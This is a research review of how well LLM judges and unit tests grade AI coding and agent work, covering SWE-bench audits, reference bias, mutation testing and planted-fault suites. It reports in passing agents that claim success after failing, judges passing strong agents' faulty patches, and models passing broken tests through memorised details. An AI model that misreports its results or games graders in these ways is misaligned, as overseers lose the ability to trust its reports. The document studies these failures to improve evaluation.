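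Guan and colleagues also grouped the submissions by the score each received with the reference, and checked how the scores changed without it. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 rose by 0.14 on average, while those above 0.75 fell by 0.02. They argue that if the reference had led the judge to penalize correct alternatives, the effect would appear in the top group. But a correct patch that the judge had marked down would be in a lower group, and its score would rise when the reference was removed, which is the pattern they found. Partial fixes that the judge recognizes as partial only with the reference would produce the same pattern.

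The comparison shows that seeing the official fix makes this judge stricter. To find out whether it is stricter on incomplete fixes or on valid alternatives, someone would have to label the patches whose verdicts changed, without knowing which verdict came from which condition.

### Rubrics written without the reference

Withholding the reference does not necessarily remove the preference for work that resembles it. In the experiment by Gerek and colleagues, a language model explored each software repository as it stood before the fix and wrote a checklist of weighted criteria. All it learned about the official patch was its number of lines, which set the approximate length of the checklist. Its instructions were to write criteria that any correct solution could meet. A second model then marked each criterion as met or unmet, using only the issue, the checklist and the submitted patch:

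score = total weight of criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The judge scored 7,291 of the 7,299 labelled patches; the other eight were too long for it. Patches that passed the tests scored 0.836 on average, and those that failed scored 0.513.

To measure resemblance, Gerek and colleagues replaced the variable names, numbers and text strings in each patch's added lines with placeholders, so that renaming a variable would make no difference. They counted a submitted patch as written differently if it contained fewer than half of the three-symbol sequences in the reference patch. By this measure, 38% of the passing patches were written differently.

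| | Written like the reference | Written differently |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of passing patches | 0.872 | 0.777 |
| Average on criteria about which files and symbols to change | 0.793 | 0.680 |
| Chance of outscoring a failing patch for the same issue | 88.5% | 75.9% |

The last row uses the 198 issues with both kinds of passing patch, and counts a tie as half a win. A judge that measured only resemblance to the reference would do little better than 50% on the patches written differently, so this one is clearly responding to something more. But it still separates passing patches from failing ones less well when the passing patches are written differently than when they look like the reference.

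The preference is strongest on criteria about where to make the change, which suggests that the model wrote some requirements too narrowly despite its instructions. The model may also have memorized the official fixes, which were all public before it was trained. Or the official developers may have chosen the obvious way to make a small fix, and patches that avoid it may more often be incomplete in ways the tests miss. The data cannot separate these explanations. Text similarity is also an imperfect guide to method, because two programs can use the same method but share little code.

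The labels come from tests, so these results omit valid alternatives that the tests reject. In one issue, a Django date form crashes when the year is too large. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended the existing error handler to cover the crash, but the tests require the exact text that the official fix returns, which isn't in the issue. All 15 patches count as failures, although nine met every criterion on the checklist.

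Gerek and colleagues also found that passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest system, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest. This suggests that a validation may not hold as systems improve.

They interpret the high scores as partial credit, since a strong system's failures may meet most of the requirements. The test records offer some support for this. Of the weakest system's failing patches, 3.8% either passed some of the tests that the fix was meant to satisfy or passed all of them but broke something else, compared with 29.8% of the strongest system's. But even among patches that passed none of those tests, scores rose with the system's success rate, so partial success on the tests cannot fully explain the high scores. A judge that has to return a pass or a fail is also likely to pass a faulty patch that looks nearly complete.

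### False passes from stronger agents

Li measured this directly, using patches from 35 agents in the main experiment. The agents all ran commands through the same simple software, mini-SWE-agent, but used different models and settings. Their success rates ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. Each judge received the repository name, the issue and the patch, but no reference, tests or record of the agent's work, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The labels came from test results.

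Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through. The main analysis uses the other three, with 8,743 patches graded by all of them.

| Judge | Median false-fail rate | Median false-pass rate | Range of false-pass rates across agents | Correlation between agents' success and false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.6% | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 0.827 |
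| GPT-5 mini | 13.1% | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 0.764 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22.2% | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 0.865 |

The same judge can therefore catch nearly all of one agent's faulty patches but pass most of another's, so a single false-pass rate for the judge would not be accurate for either agent.

The correlations in the last column account for the fact that strong agents fail mostly on hard issues. For each failed patch, Li compared the judge's verdict with its verdicts on other agents' failed patches for the same issue. An agent's average difference shows whether the judge passes that agent's failed patches more often than those of other agents. Li then ranked the agents by this difference and by success rate. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.819 over the three judges, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21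 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li also shuffled the verdicts 200 times among patches with the same issue and test result, and no shuffle produced a correlation as large.

The judges also passed more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller than the one for faulty patches. The gap between a judge's pass rates on correct and faulty patches therefore shrank as agents improved, which means the judge became worse at telling them apart.

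After submitting the paper, Li repeated the test with eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 issues. The average correlation was 0.944. Assigning the eight success rates to the configurations at random would give a correlation this strong about once in 10,000 tries. The pattern is not limited to mini-SWE-agent, but both experiments used the same issues, judges and kind of label. They also compared existing agents, which differ in many ways besides ability, so they cannot show that greater ability causes the false passes.

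Coding agents usually finish with a message describing what they did, but Li found no clear evidence that these messages persuade judges to pass incorrect patches. For 21 agents and 100 issues, Li showed the judges the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own message, or the patch with the same agent's message about another issue. The agent's own message changed the false-pass rate by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, all compatible with no effect. Persuasive messages also could not have produced the main result, because the judges there saw only patches.

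### The missing human labels

Errors in the tests could produce the same trend. Suppose the tests for an issue reject every solution except the official one. All the agents then fail, but the strong agents' patches may be correct and the weak agents' patches wrong. A good judge would pass the strong agents' patches, and the analysis would record these verdicts as false passes. Comparing agents on the same issue does not remove this problem.

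The judges passed failed patches much more often on issues that few other agents had solved. The false-pass rate fell by 38 to 48 points as the share of other agents with a passing patch rose from none to all. Issues that almost nobody solves may have deceptive faults, but they may also have unfair tests, like the Django date form.

Li used another language model, GPT-5.5, to check the labels on 489 patches, giving it the official fix and the tests but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Among 175 patches that failed the tests but that most judges passed, its label differed from the test result on 41, or 23%. So perhaps a quarter of these apparent false passes were correct. The share was no higher for strong agents than for weak ones, and adjusting the error rates for it barely changed the trend.

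GPT-5.5 is a poor substitute for an expert, though. It could see the official fix while grading, so it may have undervalued the same alternative fixes that the tests reject, and it may share other biases with the judges. Li prepared a blind review of 489 patches by two people, but neither had supplied any labels when the paper was last revised. Until they do, the rise in false passes on code shows only that the judges disagreed with the tests more often, and an unknown part of it may come from judges passing correct patches that the tests reject.

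AgentRewardBench does have expert labels for its web-browsing attempts, and they show the same pattern. Li reanalyzed the verdicts of 15 evaluators on 1,106 of these attempts. All 15 passed failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. They all passed failures by the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, less often, by an average of 6.7 points. But with only four agents, the trend could easily be due to chance.

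### Comparing a new version with the old one

A judge whose error rates are the same for the new and current versions of an agent understates the gap between them. Li examined 20 pairs of successive versions and found that the judges instead overstated the improvement by an average of 2.8 points. In one pair, a configuration change lowered the success rate by 0.4 points as measured by the tests, but raised it by 8.0 points as graded by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 as graded by GPT-6 Sol.

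Three judges each assessed 20 pairs, giving 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge found a statistically clear improvement where the test results were inconclusive. In three others, the judge missed an improvement that the tests had detected. No judge confidently preferred the worse version, so the main danger in these data is misplaced confidence in an upgrade.

An obvious remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on the old version and use them to correct the new version's score:

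corrected success rate = (measured pass rate − old false-pass rate) / (old pass rate on correct work − old false-pass rate)

The formula is exact if the error rates have not changed. If they have, it can make the comparison much worse, as in this invented example.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 55% | 60% |
| Share of correct work that the judge passes | 85% | 90% |
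| Share of faulty work that the judge passes | 50% | 60% |
| Measured pass rate | 69% | 78% |
| Success rate after correction with the old error rates | 55% | 80% |

The true gap is 5 points, the uncorrected gap is about 9, and the corrected gap is 25. The judge's greater leniency toward the new version adds 7 points to the measured pass rate, and the formula divides those 7 points by 0.35, the difference between the judge's two pass rates on the old version. This divisor is smaller, and the error larger, when the judge is worse at telling correct work from faulty work. In Li's experiment, the correction made 59 of 60 comparisons worse and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

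An agent's habits can shift the error rates as much as its ability does. Li also had judges grade conversations in which two customer-service agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, handled requests for a simulated shop. The final state of the shop's database showed that GPT-4o succeeded 9 points less often than Claude, but GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, rated it 18 points higher.

Under the shop's written policy, agents were not allowed to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, and GPT-4o did it much less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Sol had been prompted to judge whether the agent followed the policy, so these rejections may have been right under its rubric, but the database check doesn't cover the rule. Testers have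 to confirm that the labels and the rubric measure the same thing before they call such a verdict a false fail.

### Validating the judge again

A judge validated on last year's agents may have different error rates on this year's. Some teams monitor a judge by periodically having it regrade a fixed set of labelled work. This can show whether the judge has changed, for instance after its provider updates the model, but it can't show errors on a new agent's work because the set contains none of it.

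Li recommends a fresh audit for each release. The team draws tasks at random, obtains labels for both versions' attempts at them, and estimates the difference from those labels, using the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks only to make the estimate more precise. On the coding tasks, with 80 labelled, the verdicts narrowed the 95% interval for the difference between two versions only slightly, from 14.9 points wide to 14.2. Li suggests 40 labelled tasks as a rough minimum, but detecting small improvements takes far more. To detect a 5-point gap between versions whose results differ on a quarter of tasks, a team with a pool of 300 tasks would have to label about 217 of them, or 202 with a fairly good judge.

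An audit of the judge should report false passes and false fails separately for each agent, and group valid alternatives separately, because a new agent may solve tasks in ways that no earlier agent did. The false-pass rate becomes harder to estimate as agents improve, because they produce fewer faulty attempts to test the judge on. The best agent in Li's main experiment had only about 56 failures on 250 issues. If a judge passed 60% of them, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate on that agent would run from 47% to 72%.

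## Unit tests and other coded graders under the same tests

Unit tests can also reward resemblance to a reference, as the tests for the Django date form did. The developer who writes a fix often writes its tests too, and may test for details of that fix that the task never required.

The loan program can show how. Its formula divides by zero when the interest rate is zero. Suppose a user reports the crash and asks for the loan divided by the number of payments in that case. The reference fix puts this calculation in a new function:

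```python
def interest_free_payment(loan, n):
    return loan / n

def payment(loan, r, n):
    if r == 0:
        return interest_free_payment(loan, n)
    return loan * r / (1 - (1 + r) ** -n)
```

Another developer fixes the bug without a new function:

```python
def payment(loan, r, n):
    if r == 0:
        return loan / n
    return loan * r / (1 - (1 + r) ** -n)
```

The two versions of `payment` return the same result for every input. But the author of the reference wrote this test:

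```python
from loans import interest_free_payment

def test_zero_rate():
    assert interest_free_payment(1200, 12) == 100
```

The second fix fails, because the test imports a function that only the reference contains. The user's report never mentioned that function, so nobody working from the report could know its name. A test of the behaviour that the user asked for would accept both fixes:

```python
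from loans import payment

def test_zero_rate():
    assert payment(1200, 0, 12) == 100
```

We can add two faulty fixes. One defines `interest_free_payment` but never calls it, so the program still crashes. The other returns `loan / 12` when the rate is zero, however many payments there are.

| Fix | Right verdict | Test of the new function | Test of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | pass | pass | pass |
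| Correct, no new function | pass | fail | pass |
| New function never called | fail | pass | fail |
| Always divides by 12 | fail | fail | pass |

The test of the new function gives the same four verdicts as the judge that measured resemblance in the earlier loan example. The test of the payment is better, but it misses the error in the last fix because its only loan has 12 payments. Adding a second loan with 24 payments would catch that error.

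### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from past changes to open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and the benchmark grades the agent's patch with tests from the developers' change. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review a sample of these tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 tasks that passed the review.

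Many faults survived too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation, which OpenAI calls narrow tests.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out, which it calls wide tests.
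- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One narrow test closely resembles the loan example. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers created for their fix and that the issue does not mention. A patch that reads type hints correctly but has no function of that name fails with an import error. A wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics package, where the developers fixed three bugs in one change. The task describes only one of them, and models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

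The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. If every other task were sound, 16.4% of the full set would be faulty. The audit is also a poor guide to overly lenient tests because it left out the tasks that o3 passed every time.

Over-specific tests also favor models that have seen the reference. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An agent without that memory could write an equally good patch and fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set built in a similar way.

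It later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). The engineers formed a first opinion before reading the automated analysis, so their agreement with it is more informative than if they had read it first. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

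Besides over-specific tests, the faults included low test coverage, which engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A model may therefore still be able to pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, or guessed or remembered the details that strict tests required.

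Other audits found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable and reports that some tests require the exact class names in the original code. Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reports 8% false passes and 25% false fails from SWE-bench Pro's tests. Datacurve has an interest in the result, but OpenAI also found both kinds of error, even though it had recommended SWE-bench Pro.

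Some researchers assume that false fails do not occur. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review agents' patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and called this assumption fairly reasonable. The assumption is doubtful for tasks like the pyreverse one, where a maintainer might well accept a good patch with a different function name.

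### SWE-ABS

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for faulty tests by altering patches instead of auditing tasks by hand. It also writes new tests to fill the gaps it finds.

The system first gives GPT-5 the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and asks for more tests. It then prompts GPT-5 to loosen any new test that depends on the reference, such as one that requires an exact error message or an order that the issue doesn't specify. Finally, it finds the lines of code that affect the patch or depend on it, and asks for tests that run any of those lines the new tests missed.

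A test can run a line without checking its result, so the next stage uses mutation testing. GPT-5 alters the reference patch so that it behaves wrongly but still passes the original tests. GPT-5 is told not to make changes that only restructure the code harmlessly. Three language models then vote on whether each altered patch concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference. Their majority vote on equivalence matched a human label for 98 of 100 randomly chosen patches.

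The system runs the altered patches through the new tests and looks for two kinds of wrong verdict.

| Altered patch | Passes the new tests | Fails the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | Right verdict | Over-specific test |
| Not equivalent | Blind spot | Right verdict |

One error the tests missed was in Astropy, a package for astronomers. Its file reader was supposed to recognise "NO", a marker for missing data, in any mix of capitals and small letters. An altered patch recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the existing tests used only the first two.

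GPT-5 repairs a blind spot by adding a test that the reference passes and the altered patch fails. It repairs an over-specific test by loosening it until the reference and the equivalent patch both pass.

Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent fell to fifth place as its success rate dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The table shows how much each stage contributed.

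| New tests | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First set from GPT-5 | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
| After adding tests for missed lines | 198 of 500 | 11.3 points |
| After adding tests based on altered patches | 251 of 500 | 14.6 points |

Most of the fall came from asking a model for more tests, but the altered patches exposed problems in another 53 tasks. Results were similar on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average success rate fell by 16.5 points. A benchmark can therefore be hard for agents and still have weak tests.

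All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores lay within 8.4 points of one another, so small changes could reorder them. An earlier method, UTBoost, changed 24 ranks even though it lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average. Yu and colleagues also tested 29 agents that worked only through a command line and whose original scores ranged more widely, from 8% to 74.4%. Seventeen kept their rank, and none moved more than three places.

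Yu and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, which assumes that the new tests are right. They inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks still had over-specific tests after the automatic repair. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in pytest, a testing tool, that occurred when it tried to display certain data. The reference fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit, although the issue didn't. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests by hand before calculating the final results. Excluding the new tests for those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683 and the average drop in success rate to 11.2 points.

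The 10.6% that they call a false-negative rate is the share of tasks with an over-specific test (53 tasks). The share of correct patches that those tests reject could be higher or lower.

Some of the remaining tests may also require more than the issue does. In the paper's main example, the issue calls for Django to pass a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, and 25 agent patches did not convert the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, while a new test uses a number. Failing on a number is a real weakness, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. OpenAI's reviewers might have called the new test a wide test.

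Yu and colleagues manually sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but neither their preprint nor their later conference slides list a category for correct patches that the new tests wrongly rejected. The analysis therefore doesn't show how many of the 100 patches were really wrong.

The method is much better at finding blind spots than at finding over-specific tests. GPT-5 is told to write faulty patches, so it produces equivalent ones only when it fails. In one case, GPT-5 explained how it had changed the grid lines in a plotting package, but its patch was the reference with a comment removed. Almost any test that accepts the reference would accept that patch too. To find over-specific tests, the system would need correct patches that deliberately differ from the reference, such as the loan fix without the new function.

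The altered patches also cannot expose over-specific tests in the original benchmark, because each patch has to pass those tests. Yu and colleagues did not regrade any agent patch that had failed the original tests, so success rates could not rise. A correct pyreverse patch with no `get_annotation` function still counts as a failure. The top agent's 62.2% is not an estimate of its true success rate, because the new tests removed some false passes but no false fails.

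### GameEngineBench

Testers can also try to prevent both errors when they design a benchmark. For *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed features from existing Unreal Engine 5 video games and asked agents to restore them. Each of the 110 tasks specifies the required behaviour, and they linked 1,032 of their 1,114 tests to particular requirements. To check damage in a multiplayer game, for example, a test can injure a character on the server and check that a connected player's copy of the game shows the new health value. The result of such a test does not depend on the names or structure of the agent's code.

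The tests went through four main checks.

| Work graded | Result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions, in two grading runs | 220 of 220 passed | Tests that reject the reference |
| Projects with the feature still missing | Required to fail before a task was accepted | Tests that accept unfinished work |
| Reference solutions with one planted fault | 550 of 567 rejected | Blind spots |
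| Agent submissions that experts also reviewed | 195 of 195 verdicts upheld | Blind spots and over-specific tests |

The first check is the baseline check from the loan example, which takes little effort. Two of the reference runs failed at first because one test was sensitive to the computer's workload, but they passed when La and colleagues repeated them on an idle machine. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the same check on Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. All 113 reference solutions failed at first because Kim's setup lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, for reasons not yet known. According to Epoch AI, a research group, DeepSWE's tests are hand-written to check behaviour instead of a specific implementation, so even well-designed tests need the baseline check.

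Passing this check does little to rule out over-specific tests, because a reference solution contains whatever its own tests require. The reference fix for pyreverse, for example, has a `get_annotation` function.

The planted faults cover 72 of the tasks. In 110 of the faulty copies, La and colleagues kept the code's declarations but removed the behaviour behind them. These copies look much like the reference but do not work, and the tests rejected 108 of them. The overall detection rate of 97.0% is an upper bound, as La and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used the same faults to find and fix weak tests.

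None of the first three checks includes a correct solution that differs from the reference, so the evidence on false fails comes mainly from the expert review. Two game developers reviewed submissions from five agent configurations on each of 39 randomly chosen tasks. Both developers reviewed 30 of the submissions, initially agreed on 27, and resolved the other three by discussion. Across all graded submissions, 23% passed, so the review probably included more than 100 rejections.

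If the 195 verdicts were independent, finding no errors would put the true error rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. But an over-specific test can affect all five submissions for its task. Treating each task as one case raises the limit to about 9%, so a few of the 43 tasks that no agent solved could be faulty.

### Adding a judge

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a judge make the final decision. Their benchmark has 109 tasks from recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Users often add requirements during such sessions, and Wu and colleagues found that fixed tests could miss these, reject valid alternatives or require things the user had never asked for.

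Tests are still run, but only as evidence. A model first writes a weighted list of goals for each task, and may consult the reference patch to work out what behaviour the user wanted. The list then stays the same for every agent. A judge inspects the agent's finished code, can run it, and marks each goal as met or unmet. As in the experiment by Gerek and colleagues, the score is the weighted share of goals met. An attempt passes if it scores at least 0.85.

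This replaces the tests' errors with those of the judge and its rubric. Wu and colleagues had usable reference patches for 93 tasks, but only 73 of the patches passed (78%). About 35% of the goals the patches missed were about process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining the change to the user. A finished patch cannot show either. Other failures came from incomplete reference patches or real faults in the original work, which the judge was right to reject.

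Wu and colleagues argue that these problems affect all agents alike, so comparisons between them remain fair. That is plausible for goals that no patch can meet, but a judge's errors can also depend on the agent. Li found that judges passed faulty patches from strong agents more often than those from weak ones. The human study in *SWE-Together* doesn't address this, because its annotators tried to tell simulated users from real ones and did not check the judge's verdicts.

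Combining the two verdicts by a fixed rule is not a simple solution either. Suppose the tests pass 10% of faulty work and fail 20% of correct work, while the judge passes 30% of faulty work and fails 10% of correct work, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 10% | 20% | 0.85 |
| Judge alone | 30% | 10% | 0.80 |
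| Pass only if both pass | 3% | 28% | 0.845 |
| Pass if either passes | 37% | 2% | 0.805 |
| An expert settles disagreements | 3% | 2% | 0.975 |

Requiring both the tests and the judge to pass the work reduces false passes but adds false fails, and accepting a pass from either does the reverse. Neither rule has a higher balanced accuracy than the tests alone. Sending disagreements to an expert gives a large gain, but the expert would have to review 26% of the correct work and 34% of the faulty work. The reviewers of SWE-Cycle's judge settled disagreements of this kind.

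The gain is smaller if the tests and the judge tend to make the same mistakes. This is likely when the tests and the rubric come from the same reference solution. A valid alternative solution may then fail both, and the expert would never see it.

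## Whether results on synthetic variants carry over to real attempts

Yen and colleagues call the two tests complementary, which could mean only that each reveals something the other misses. Testers on a budget often need more than that, because they want results on cheap synthetic variants to predict how a judge will grade real attempts, which are expensive to label.

### The argument for using both tests

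Testers who alter a correct piece of work know the right verdict on the result, provided the edit did what they intended. But a model that writes variants doesn't always follow its instructions. To test SANE, Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 write the variants and checked them by majority vote of three GPT-5.2 verdicts. Among test designs that suited the judge, only 71% of the generated cases made the intended change, compared with 86% for the Judge Reliability Harness run with the same model. Testers therefore have to check the variants before they know the right verdict, and that check can also be wrong.

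Altering one thing at a time also lets testers attribute a changed verdict to that alteration, once they allow for variation between runs. But this only shows how the judge treats a single fault in otherwise sound work. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* points out that real diagrams of software systems often contain several inconsistencies that affect one another. A judge that catches a fault when it appears alone may miss it beside a more obvious one. Edits can also leave traces. Zhang and Li (2026) altered biological data files for *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, and during development one agent discovered a swap from a file name in the header of a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every file, altered or not, through the same program to remove such clues.

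Agent attempts contain natural errors and unfamiliar structures that edited work lacks, but each collection reflects particular agents under particular conditions. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents, used a second model to re-examine some of a judge's positive scores and found 143 that the record of the agent's work did not support. The judge had often mistaken plausible text for completed work, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop or had run out of time. The mix of these patterns changed with how the agents were deployed, and the failures were concentrated in a few locally run models. In Li's coding experiment, a judge's false-pass rate also varied greatly from agent to agent.

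The argument also assumes, with good evidence, that each set contains cases absent from the other. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents on simulated customer-service tasks sometimes reported success when they had failed. Five judge models could barely tell these reports from true ones. None scored a randomly chosen true success above a randomly chosen false one more than 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A suite would omit this failure if its writers had not thought of it. Severe failures in school software, by contrast, are too rare in real use to test a judge on, so Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues had to write their own examples for *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026).

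Testers can narrow the difference between the two sets by taking each new kind of error they find in real attempts and planting it in as many synthetic variants as they like. Real attempts are most useful for finding new kinds of error, and synthetic variants for measuring how often a judge misses known ones. Showing that a judge's score on one test predicts its score on the other would still require experiments that measure both.

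### Ranking judges

To help a developer choose between judges, a test suite only has to rank them correctly. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* checked whether planted errors can do this. Three models, each with two prompts, compared class diagrams with written descriptions of software systems. A class diagram shows the main concepts in a system and how they relate. The judges listed the faults they found in 547 diagrams, each with one planted defect, and caught 82.4% of the defects overall.

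Four human annotators then reviewed all 428 faults that the same judges reported in ten unaltered diagrams.

| Model | Planted defects caught | Reported faults that the reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |

GPT-5 mini is almost as good as GPT-5.3-Codex at finding planted defects, but nearly two-thirds of its complaints about unaltered diagrams were invalid. A judge that lists many faults is more likely to name the planted one by luck, and the judges listed an average of about seven faults per unaltered diagram.

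Across the six judges, each a combination of model and prompt, the correlation between the two measures was 0.624, and the measures agreed on which judge was better in 11 of 15 pairs. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings of six judges would agree on at least 11 pairs about one time in seven.

The disagreement is not clear evidence against planted errors either, because the planted errors tested which defects a judge missed, while the human review tested how often it reported faults without reason. Unaltered controls would have revealed GPT-5 mini's false alarms without any agent attempts. The human standard was also uncertain, since two annotators initially gave the same label to only 65% of the reported faults.

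The researchers also inspected 79 mutants that had proved difficult in pilot runs. They confirmed that the change made the diagram worse in 69 of them, but it did little harm in the other ten. Because they chose difficult cases, the share of nearly harmless changes in the whole suite is probably lower than the 13% found in this sample.

Ludwick and Hsiao offer better evidence that a synthetic suite can rank judges. They tested 11 models as judges of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary is true to its source. They ranked the judges by the share of SANE's tests each one passed, and again by how well each one scored faithful summaries above unfaithful ones in FaithBench, a set of summaries written by language models and labelled by people. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.852. The corresponding correlation for the Judge Reliability Harness was 0.100.

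The harness gave similarly high scores to judges of very different quality. Most of its tests check only invariance, so passing them is weak evidence that a judge can recognize an unfaithful summary. SANE uses tests written for the particular criterion, and its scores covered a range nearly three times as wide.

But the comparison used 165 SANE cases and only 55 from the harness, so the harness ranking is noisier. With 11 judges, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.5 to 0.7 for the harness. SANE's tests clearly carry some information about performance on natural errors, and the harness's tests may also carry some.

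The result also covers only one criterion, faithfulness, and only short summaries. SANE generated tests for five criteria, but only faithfulness had both a suitable human-labelled benchmark and applicable tests from both tools. Even a correct ranking of judges doesn't guarantee correct error rates. If every judge missed natural errors at twice the rate it missed planted ones, the ranking would still be correct, but the miss rates measured on planted errors would be half the real ones.

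A study of older evaluation measures suggests that success on one kind of task may not extend to others. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They ranked measures such as BLEU by how closely their scores followed the damage, and compared this ranking with one based on human judgments of real outputs.

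For answers to questions in Czech, the correlation between the rankings reached 0.956. For news summaries, it ranged from 0.043 to 0.833, depending on which model wrote the damaged texts and how it was prompted. Most translation results were between about 0.3 and 0.55. Correlations for translation from Czech to Ukrainian were much higher, up to 0.945, partly because one family of measures discarded Cyrillic letters by default and did so poorly that almost any test would have ranked it last. Including a few very weak judges could make a suite for testing judges look better in the same way.

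### Error rates on constructed cases and agent episodes

A developer can't work out from a ranking alone how many verdicts will be wrong. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tests two evaluators on constructed cases and on agent attempts. In its benchmark, MiniWeb, agents attempt everyday tasks on 65 simulated websites. One evaluator is a set of coded verifiers that check the requests each website received. The other is a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which uses a rubric, screenshots and the same requests.

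For the constructed test, the researchers took 183 recordings of people completing the tasks. They made two more versions of each, one that stopped just before the last required step and one in which nothing happened. Both evaluators should pass the full recording and fail the other two.

They then had a person label 120 agent attempts without seeing either evaluator's verdict. The sample deliberately included many attempts on which the evaluators disagreed, so the researchers weighted the results to represent all 3,759 attempts. The false-fail rates for agent attempts in the table below are calculated from the audit's counts.

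| | Coded verifiers | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on constructed cases | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy on agent attempts | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| False-fail rate on constructed cases | 0% | 2.2% |
| False-fail rate on agent attempts | about 24% | about 17% |

Both evaluators were much more accurate on the constructed cases than on agent attempts. The verifiers did slightly better than the judge on the constructed cases, but the judge did better in the audit, although the audit's intervals overlap.

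Much of the gap comes from how the researchers built the correct cases. They left out 119 recordings that the verifiers rejected, some because the person had missed a required step and others because the task had since changed. The verifiers therefore could not fail any of the remaining recordings. The judge's reference answers came from those same recordings, so it graded each reference against itself. Like the baseline check in GameEngineBench, this test provides almost no evidence about valid alternatives.

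Comparing the two evaluators with each other would not have revealed the problem. On a later set of 3,689 agent attempts, they agreed 93.1% of the time. But in the audit, the person passed 3 of the 30 sampled attempts that both evaluators had failed. At that rate, about 226 of the 2,256 attempts that both failed would be false fails, which is roughly three-quarters of the judge's estimated errors.

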